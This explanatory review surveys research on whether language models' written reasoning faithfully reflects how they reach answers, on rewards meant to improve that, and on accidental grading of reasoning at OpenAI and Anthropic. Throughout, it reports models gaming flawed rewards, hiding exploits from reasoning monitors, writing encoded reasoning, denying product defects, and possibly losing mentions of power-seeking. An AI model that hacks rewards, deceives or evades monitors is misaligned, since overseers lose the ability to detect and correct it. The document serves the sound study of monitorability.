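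Two reward models also accepted responses with unfaithful reasoning. Among the responses they accepted, correct answers were more common than faithful reasoning, by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.2 in code. Training with such a reward model could reinforce shortcuts hidden behind well-written reasoning.

The measure can't identify a shortcut by itself. DeepSeek-R1 also settled on its answers early for MMLU-Redux questions, probably because it already knew them. Zhang and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems, where early certainty is stronger evidence of a shortcut, and they needed labelled examples to choose the threshold for flagging one.

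### One piece of reasoning, two verdicts

The hint test and the filler test can give opposite results for the same reasoning. For example, a model might answer A to a question about plant growth, then switch to C when a researcher adds black squares that mark C. Its written reasoning argues for C on the basis of soil and light and never mentions the squares, so it is unfaithful by the hint test. If the researcher then keeps the squares in the prompt but replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the model goes back to A, the same reasoning is faithful by the filler test.

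Both results are correct. The squares influenced the paragraph, which influenced the answer, so the text was necessary but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes by pairing each prompt with each piece of reasoning. The invented numbers below show the probability of answering C.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
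| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original prompt but using the new reasoning raises it by 0.50, which is the effect that passes through the text. Someone reading the new reasoning would learn which argument influenced the model but not why the model produced it.

Reasoning text can also be complete without being necessary. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, and the model writes, "The professor chose C, so I'll go with C." This fully explains the answer, so it passes the hint test. But if the researcher replaces that sentence with dots, the professor's opinion is still in the prompt and the model still answers C, so the text fails the filler test.

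Disagreements like the first one are common. In many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning that failed Zaman and Srivastava's hint test passed the filler test, and in one setting 72% did. The share was close to zero for most of the larger models' results with the metadata hint, which states the answer outright and leaves little need for an argument.

### A minimum set of tests

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that these measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use them together. It also warns that training on one may not improve the others, so a developer should keep the tests out of the reward. Four tests are affordable for most developers and need no access to the model's internals beyond the ability to edit its reasoning:

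1. **Hints.** Use one that the model could easily mention, such as a professor's opinion, and one that it could easily pass over, such as marks beside an option. Record how often the model follows the hint and how often it says so. Include hints that agree with its original answer, to catch a habit of crediting every hint.
2. **Replacement.** Replace the reasoning with dots, then with reasoning for a different answer, and record how often the answer changes.
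3. **Planted errors.** Put an error in a step just before the model would check it, and record how often the model catches it. Do the same with sound steps to count false alarms.
4. **Early answers.** Make the model answer after each step, and compare the point where its answer stops changing with the point where the text announces it.

The developer should run all four tests on the same questions before and after training, and also on a version of the model trained with only the outcome reward. A better model relies less on its written reasoning, so the developer should report results for easy and hard questions separately. Small changes are weak evidence. With 200 cases before training and 200 after, a rise in hint mentions from 30% to 40% is only about twice its standard error.

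| Hints mentioned | Answer depends on the text | Planted errors caught | Answer settles early | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Same or more | More | Same or less | The text has become a better account, and the checks do more work |
| More | Same | Same | Same | The model mentions hints more readily but reasons as before |
| Same | Same | Same, with more claims of checking | Same | The reward has paid for the claims and not for the checks |
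| Fewer | Same | Same | Same | The text still leads to the answer but leaves out more of what shaped it |
| Same | Less | Same | More | The questions have become easy for the model, or it has found a shortcut |
| Fewer | Less | Fewer | More | The model increasingly writes its reasoning to fit an answer it already has |

When a model's answer settles earlier in its reasoning and depends less on the text, the model may have become more skilled or may be using a shortcut. The developer can find out which by removing the suspected cue or correcting the flawed grader. If accuracy collapses, the model was using the shortcut, however careful its reasoning sounds. If accuracy holds, the model has the skill, and the developer should repeat the tests on harder questions, where the model needs its written steps more.

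## Rewarding faithfulness directly

If a test can detect unfaithful reasoning, a developer might put the test into the reward. *Position* recommends this for tests that compare what the reasoning implies with what the model does on a changed input. However, the model might learn to pass the test without its reasoning becoming more faithful. The choice of test also matters because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a model can depend heavily on reasoning text that misdescribes how it got its answer. Rewarding dependence can therefore increase dependence without improving faithfulness.

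### Why2Speak: a bonus for depending on the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. The model reads the conversation so far, writes its reasoning and then chooses to speak or stay silent. It should speak at only about 13% of decision points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong fact.

They compared two rewards. One gave 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The other added a bonus:

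reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision when the reasoning is cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. A correct final decision therefore earns 1.3 if it differs from the decision at the cutoff, and 1 if it doesn't.

Neither reward clearly improved the decisions. Macro-F1, which weights speaking and silence equally, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the accuracy-only reward, and 0.500 with the bonus. It was 0.549 with a variant of the bonus that compared the full reasoning with no reasoning.

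To measure how much the untrained model's decisions depend on its reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning in half, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which this model does almost every time when it has no reasoning. The 27.7% is therefore not good evidence that the decisions depend on the reasoning's content, since disrupting the reasoning in any way pushes the model back towards speaking.

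The gap between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of dependence on content. It shows how much more often the decision stays the same with the first half of the real reasoning than with meaningless text. The reward did not include this comparison, so a model could earn the bonus by becoming dependent on having some text before its decision, whatever the text said. Mendi and Bent offer this as one explanation for their negative result.

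They trained three models with each reward, using different random seeds. The table shows the gap after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

No run reached the untrained model's 12.6, so the bonus did not make decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning than before training. The conclusion from a single pair of runs would have depended on the seed. The first pair favours the bonus and the third favours the accuracy-only reward, although the gap in every run was statistically significant across test questions. The bonus has the higher average, but if the two rewards had the same effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

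Weak training is another possible explanation. In the original setup, all the attempts within a group earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. More varied sampling cut this to about 3 in 16 without improving the decisions, but that check did not measure dependence.

The reasoning text seemed to improve. GPT-5 sorted the model's stated reasons for speaking into five categories, and its choice matched the intended category in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% with the accuracy-only reward and 47.4% with the bonus. The categories are unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on only 38.3% of examples. Even if the improvement is real, it makes the stated reasons more accurate about the conversation, and they may still not be why the model spoke.

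### Other problems with rewarding dependence

A measure of faithfulness can be wrong even before it is used in training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, the answer probabilities shifted less for Qwen. A reward based on that shift would have favoured the DeepSeek model, which acknowledged the hint less often.

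Their method keeps the reward the same but changes how the model learns from it. One version stops the training update from directly strengthening the model's attention from the answer back to the prompt, so more of the learning has to go through the reasoning. The versions they tested made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning on arithmetic and code-repair tasks.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a different failure, in models that answer questions about images. The reward gave credit only if the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. Some training prompts contained a correct caption or correct reasoning, and the models learned to follow that text because doing so earned full credit.

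### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward reasoning text for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the reasoning text reduces uncertainty about the output.

Suppose a model answers A in half of its attempts at a question and B in the other half. If the reasoning always determines the answer, it provides one bit of information about that answer, the same amount as learning the result of a fair coin toss. If it leaves the odds at 50–50, it provides none. If it always makes one of the answers 90% likely, it provides 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits on average.

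In training, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a score:

score = log(probability of its output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output given each attempt's reasoning)

Suppose half of the reasoning texts make A 90% likely and the other half make B 90% likely. An attempt that argues for A scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 if it answers A and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 if it answers B. If all 16 texts point equally strongly to A, answering A scores zero, because the other texts make that answer just as likely. The program computes this score without labels, divides it by the output's length, scales and caps it, and adds it to the task reward.

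Anwar and colleagues tested this on tasks with a planted flaw. The coding task let programs pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests, and the mathematics task accepted any negative number. A third task, translating theorems into the formal language Lean, accepted trivial statements that compiled. Another language model monitored the reasoning, and some versions of the reward were higher when the model did not look suspicious to this monitor.

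GPT-5.4-mini then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounts for the final answer.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow the reasoning, was above 3.9 out of 4 in every case, even when the text left out most of what a reader needed.

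With the mutual information reward, the coding models unlearned the exploit, the mathematics models never learned it, and the Lean models used it less. In one mathematics example, two models both reasoned their way to 1/2, but the one trained without this reward answered −50, while the one trained with it answered 1/2. The correct answer was 1/5, so the reward had made the reasoning text and the output consistent, but both were still wrong.

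### Repairing degraded reasoning

Anwar and colleagues also used the mutual information reward without a task reward, adding a penalty for changing the model's outputs. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which made its reasoning less complete, and then tried to make it more complete again. Coverage is scored from 0 to 1 on questions from GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Median length in tokens |
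|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 45% | 886 |
| Original, then mutual information | 0.92 | 50% | 950 |
| Shortened | 0.74 | 46% | 256 |
| Shortened, then mutual information with a strong penalty | 0.81 | 47% | 341 |
| Shortened, then mutual information with a weak penalty | 0.86 | 46% | 598 |

The repair restored most of the lost coverage. At the weak penalty, however, the reasoning also became more than twice as long, so some of the gain may come from writing more. For the original, undegraded model, the improvements in coverage and accuracy are small enough to be noise.

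Another test used a customer-service model that other researchers had trained on documents containing instructions to hide product defects and a warning that a monitor would read its reasoning. The model denied known defects in 75.7% of cases. After training with the mutual information reward, it disclosed them every time, and the monitor's accuracy at spotting deception rose from 72.8% to 100%. The increase is weak evidence that the monitor got better at detecting deception, because a monitor that always answers "honest" would also score 100% on a model that never deceives.

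This repair changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. Similarly, when Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way, the share of harmful or deceptive test requests that it carried out fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%, although harm was not part of the reward. These changes are welcome, but a developer who wanted a clearer account of the existing model's behaviour would have ended up with a model that behaves differently.

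The reward also needs careful tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter coding model, a low cap on the mutual information term failed to prevent the exploit, while a high cap led to very simple reasoning and degenerate answers.

### What mutual information leaves open

The easiest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, or to 26.0% when the model was given a full description of the reward formula. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, because explicit attempts were rare (about 1%) and the mutual information estimate changed little. The copying is still a warning, because the model changed its text in the expected direction once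 it was told what the grader rewarded.

Reasoning written in a private code would also score well, because the reward uses the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model both for solving equations and for convincing a monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the mutual information reward, the model wrote heavily encoded reasoning. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model could no longer solve the equations. Having a different model estimate the probabilities might prevent such encoding.

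The deeper problem is that text can predict an output without describing how the model reached it. Suppose a hint leads a model to answer C in half its attempts. An invented argument for C predicts that answer as well as a truthful statement that the hint says C, so both earn the same score. If the hint works every time, every attempt scores about zero, and mentioning the hint doesn't raise the score.

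OpenAI argues that developers should care about faithfulness only where it helps a monitor, because full faithfulness is too strict and may be impossible to measure. A model doing a long multiplication can leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4 without misleading anyone. Leaving out the hint still matters by this standard, because the monitor has no other way to detect its influence on the answer.

### Rewarding predictions about changed questions

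Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, deal with this problem by asking what the reasoning implies about a different input. The main version of their method has five steps:

1. A program adds a cue to a two-option question, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key.
2. The model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
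3. Another model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. It has up to ten tries to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
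5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Cases where reading the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction get extra weight.

The model can follow the cue and still be rewarded, as long as the simulator can infer this from its reasoning. Always attributing its answer to the cue would not maximize the reward, because the simulator would make wrong predictions whenever the cue had no effect.

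With GPT-OSS-120B on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the answers that the cue had changed, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%. On four datasets, a score that combines the detection rate with the avoidance of false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers barely improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text. The method usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

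With the rewriting in step 4, the combined score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On kinds of cue the model had not trained on, the scores were 81% with rewriting and about 67% without. Reinforcement learning alone lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged.

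The method worked much less well in other settings:

- When a cue argued against an option instead of for one, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for ordinary cues.
- When another model wrote the changed questions, covering many kinds of change, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers and not from its reasoning.
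- Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on these more varied questions.

One reason may be that the model's input doesn't show what the simulator will have to predict. When the researchers put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, the input didn't show which cue the model should discuss.

Hase and Potts report that too much extra weight in step 5 can also make the model follow cues more often. The reasoning usually changes a prediction only when the cue has swayed the answer, so training on those cases reinforces following the cue as well as admitting it.

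In one example, a user asks whether it was unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted her opinion in its reasoning, argued that eating the donut was only a minor offence and answered "no", but did not write that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued for "yes", wrote that it would adjust its response to her view, and answered "no". The new reasoning correctly implies that the model would have answered "yes" without her opinion. Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as what it writes, so the new reasoning may not describe how the original model worked. It would still be more useful to a reader, provided that it remains accurate on questions unlike those in training.

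### Which test to hold back

| Reward | What it rewards | How a model could game it | Test to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence bonus | A right decision that changes if the reasoning stops early | Come to need any text at all, or argue for the wrong choice and switch at the end | Filler of the same length |
| Mutual information | Reasoning that predicts the model's own output | Copy the answer, use a private code, or vary the answers between attempts | Hints, and predictions by a different model |
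| Counterfactual simulation | Reasoning that predicts the answer to a changed question | Learn to admit to familiar cues only | Cues of a different kind, including ones that argue against an option |

Of the three methods, counterfactual simulation has the strongest evidence that it makes a model's reasoning disclose what really influenced its answer, at least for cues like those in training. Mutual information is easier to apply because it needs neither labels nor changed questions, but it rewards consistency between text and output, which is a weaker property. None of these methods scores claims such as "I've checked this step", so planted errors are a suitable held-out test for all three.

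People disagree about how strict the rule on held-back tests should be. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to inspect it, because the model would learn to defeat those methods. That would rule out all three rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, though it acknowledges that this also partly trains the model to hide bad behaviour.

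A workable compromise is to train on one measure and evaluate the result with another that can fail for different reasons. Mendi and Bent did this by using activation probes for evaluation but not in the reward. Evaluating on new examples of the training test is not enough. Hase and Potts's model did well on cues it had never seen but poorly on cues that argued against an option, and a test with only the first kind would not have revealed this weakness.

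A developer can also make a held-back test less reliable without training on it. If they train ten versions with different reward weights and keep the one with the best hint score, part of that score may come from luck or from a habit that suits the test. The developer should use one test to choose between versions and save another to evaluate the chosen version.

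## Checking a model after a grader has read its reasoning

Developers can score reasoning text without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning text during the training of released models.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects graders with access to the reasoning. A scan of past training runs found such graders in part of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

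In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of that model's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes came from office tasks, tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the report gave no percentage for them. Reward code that only runs a program's tests can ignore the reasoning it receives, but in some cases the code included preference models, whose scores could depend on the reasoning's wording.

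Anthropic later found more sources of exposure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. He describes them all as lower bounds. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, which is how well another model can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, but it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. New controls are meant to keep exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform.

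Redwood Research had already criticized Anthropic over two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other affected Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid such exposure. Redwood praised Anthropic's openness and noted that its risk assessment relied little on reasoning text, so protecting the text had not been a top priority. But it argued that a company that repeats a known error across several models will be in serious trouble when models are more dangerous and AI systems do more of the development work. Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning text out of training, before OpenAI disclosed its own case.

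### Finding the affected attempts

The first step in an audit is to find out which attempts a grader scored with the reasoning included in its input. Redwood Research suggests having a person read 100 random examples of the exact input that the reward code received. This sample is more likely to miss the problem if only a few inputs contained reasoning.

| Share of attempts exposed | Example | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
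|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | about 30,000 |

The inspector also has to know that letting a grader read the model's reasoning is a fault. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger Anthropic error would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

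To test whether reward code uses a model's reasoning, a program can change only the reasoning in many finished attempts and run the code again on each. If a score changes by more than it does between identical runs, the code is using the reasoning. This also distinguishes graders that respond to the reasoning from those that receive it but ignore it.

### Comparing graders with and without access

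The developer can then score the affected attempts again with a grader that can't see the reasoning. OpenAI found no easily measured effect of letting the grader see it. Any change to a grader's prompt alters some scores, so the comparison needs a baseline. According to Redwood Research, graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.

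Differences between graders' prompts can hide the effect of letting a grader see the reasoning. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts because of their prompts, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood's reviewer suggests averaging each type of grader's scores over several prompts, then dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the reward.

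Even that ratio can understate the pressure, because GRPO scales up small differences in score when a group's attempts would otherwise tie. Developers should examine those groups separately.

The developer can test whether a grader rewards confident wording by deleting only phrases such as "I've verified each step" and scoring the attempt again. Anthropic has evidence that this kind of reward hacking is easy to miss. When it tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. One of the exceptions was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

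### Tracking the model and retraining it

The next step is to test versions of the model saved before, during and after the affected training. OpenAI used the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI has since released datasets and code for these tests, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

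A constant score is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the fault. In OLMo-3, training with only an outcome reward made the word "wait" a better sign of errors. If accidental scoring cancelled an improvement like that, the score would stay constant. Retraining the model without the fault provides the comparison. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

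A model's self-assessments can also get worse while the model stays as monitorable as before. To detect this, the developer needs to check, for each saved version of the model, how often the steps it marks "definitely" are right and how often the steps it marks "not sure" are right.

### How much pressure changes the text

Developers can also deliberately apply training pressure to the reasoning and measure how much it takes to change a given property. OpenAI ran several such experiments, and the amounts of reinforcement learning it tried did not change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

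Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, including how confident the reasoning sounds. The accidental pressure from the grader was probably too weak to change these properties substantially.

This result is the investigation's most direct evidence on whether rewarding reasoning changes a model's self-assessments, but the reward was very weak. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and access to the reasoning had little effect on its scores. A reward designed to shape confidence would apply to far more attempts and depend much more on the wording of the reasoning. Reasoning that sounds as confident as before may also have become less accurate about which steps are right.

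### Rare statements and small shares

The reviewer's main objection is that different properties of the text may respond to different amounts of pressure. Suppose a model writes in 0.1% of the affected attempts that it wants to gain power, and the grader lowers the score only when it sees this remark. The share of all attempts involved is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times larger.) Training might teach the model to stop making the remark without changing anything else about its reasoning.

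A monitor's average accuracy would barely change if the model stopped making a remark that used to appear in 0.1% of its responses. Among 10,000 test responses, about ten would have contained the remark. Even if a monitor with 80% accuracy got all ten wrong without it, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the standard error of 0.4 points. Counting the remark directly works better but takes a lot of data. To show that its frequency had halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, with a difference of twice the standard error, a developer would need about 24,000 responses from each version of the model.

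A rare but useful admission, such as "I didn't actually run this check", could also disappear. The reasoning would sound as confident as before on average, but readers would lose one of its most informative statements.

A share this small can still matter in a large enough training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had about 5.3 million attempts, and 1.5 in 100,000 of those is only about 80. In a run with a billion attempts, it would be 15,000. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), models took about 15,000 attempts to learn to exceed a stated word limit every time. The comparison is rough because the reward in that experiment encouraged only that behaviour.

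The reviewer also considers a case in which the reasoning changes the grader's score on 1% of the attempts it sees. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, up to 1.5 billion of them would be affected. That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

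Small effects can accumulate if they consistently push in the same direction. The reviewer assumes that a text effect one ten-thousandth as large would take about ten thousand times as many attempts to cause the same change, and knows of no strong evidence against this. But as a remark becomes rarer, the grader has fewer chances to penalize it, so the pressure may fade before the remark disappears.

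The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even if it had, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model carried it out. The developer would mainly lose earlier evidence that something was wrong.

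OpenAI revised its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions. Some claims in the post still rest on evidence OpenAI did not share, and the reviewer thought the post would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

### Pressure from outputs and earlier models

An audit of graders can't find every influence on the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a grader that sees only outputs can change the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the reasoning comes before the output, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. A reward for confident answers could make the reasoning sound more confident in the same ways.

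Yan and Hewitt studied flawed output rewards. They trained three models on three tasks, and trained control versions with correct rewards:

- In a writing task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward paid for exceeding it.
- In a judging task, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally, and the flawed reward paid for preferring the one by Google's Gemini.
- In a coding task, the flawed reward paid for programs that passed some tests but failed others.

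On average, 87% of the outputs exploited the flawed reward, while 5% of the control models' outputs met the same criteria. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. Some models reasoned about how to stay within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. Breaking a word limit takes little reasoning, so this may be close to a worst case for monitoring, but it happened without any grader scoring the reasoning.

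In Yan and Hewitt's remedy, a language model looks at attempts with different scores and guesses what the reward favors, so the developer doesn't need to know about the flaw. Training then continues with that description in the prompt and the flawed reward still in place. This makes the exploit visible, and it improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model openly wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

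Models also pick up habits from earlier models' text. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, some of which Anthropic had selected with filters that could see the reasoning. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions made Llama sound far less certain without making it less confident, which shows how much another model's text can affect evaluative language.

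Redwood Research suspects these other influences may matter more than the accidental grading. It thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so rewards for the output also shape the reasoning.

### Whether to score reasoning text at all

One policy is to never score reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper, recommends more generally that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

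The main argument for banning graders from reading a model's reasoning is that penalizing thoughts can teach the model to hide them. A ban is also easy to audit, because any grader with access to the reasoning violates it. But a ban would rule out useful rewards such as Mang and colleagues' rubrics, which made written mathematics more valid, and it would not stop pressure on the reasoning from outputs or earlier models. For that reason, Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

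A second policy is to score the text only against results that a program can verify. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge when this is safe. The test is whether reasoning that scores well can also describe the computation that earns the output reward. If a model is rewarded for passing tests by cheating but penalized for mentioning the cheating, the two rewards conflict, and the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. A reward for writing in capital letters causes no conflict, because the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. A reward for sound steps can improve both the reasoning and the answer. In experiments on two tasks, monitorability fell only when the rewards conflicted.

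Avoiding this conflict is not enough to make evaluative language accurate. A model can describe its whole calculation openly and still add an unjustified "definitely". The second policy addresses this directly by scoring that word against whether the step was right, so it is the most promising policy for calibrating self-assessments. Its weakness is that the check may be wrong. If a set of tests misses a bug, the model earns one reward for the faulty program and another for claiming it works.

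The third policy is to score reasoning only lightly and early in training. The argument is that a less capable model is less able to work out what the grader wants and hide its reasoning, and that a weak reward gives it less incentive to do so. Kaufmann and colleagues' results provide some support, since conflicting rewards were much harder for models to optimize than other rewards. OpenAI's tests also suggest that some properties of reasoning can survive light training pressure. However, a reward too weak to make reasoning sound more confident may also be too weak to improve its calibration.

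Developers also can't easily know in advance how much training counts as light. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned open reasoning models on just 240 examples of following instructions about their reasoning. The models became meaningfully better at following such instructions, including on a separate set of tests. Supervised examples teach a model more directly than a weak reward does, so 240 examples isn't a threshold for reinforcement learning. But a developer who chooses this policy should measure its effects on the reasoning instead of assuming that a small amount of training is harmless, especially if later models will learn from the text.
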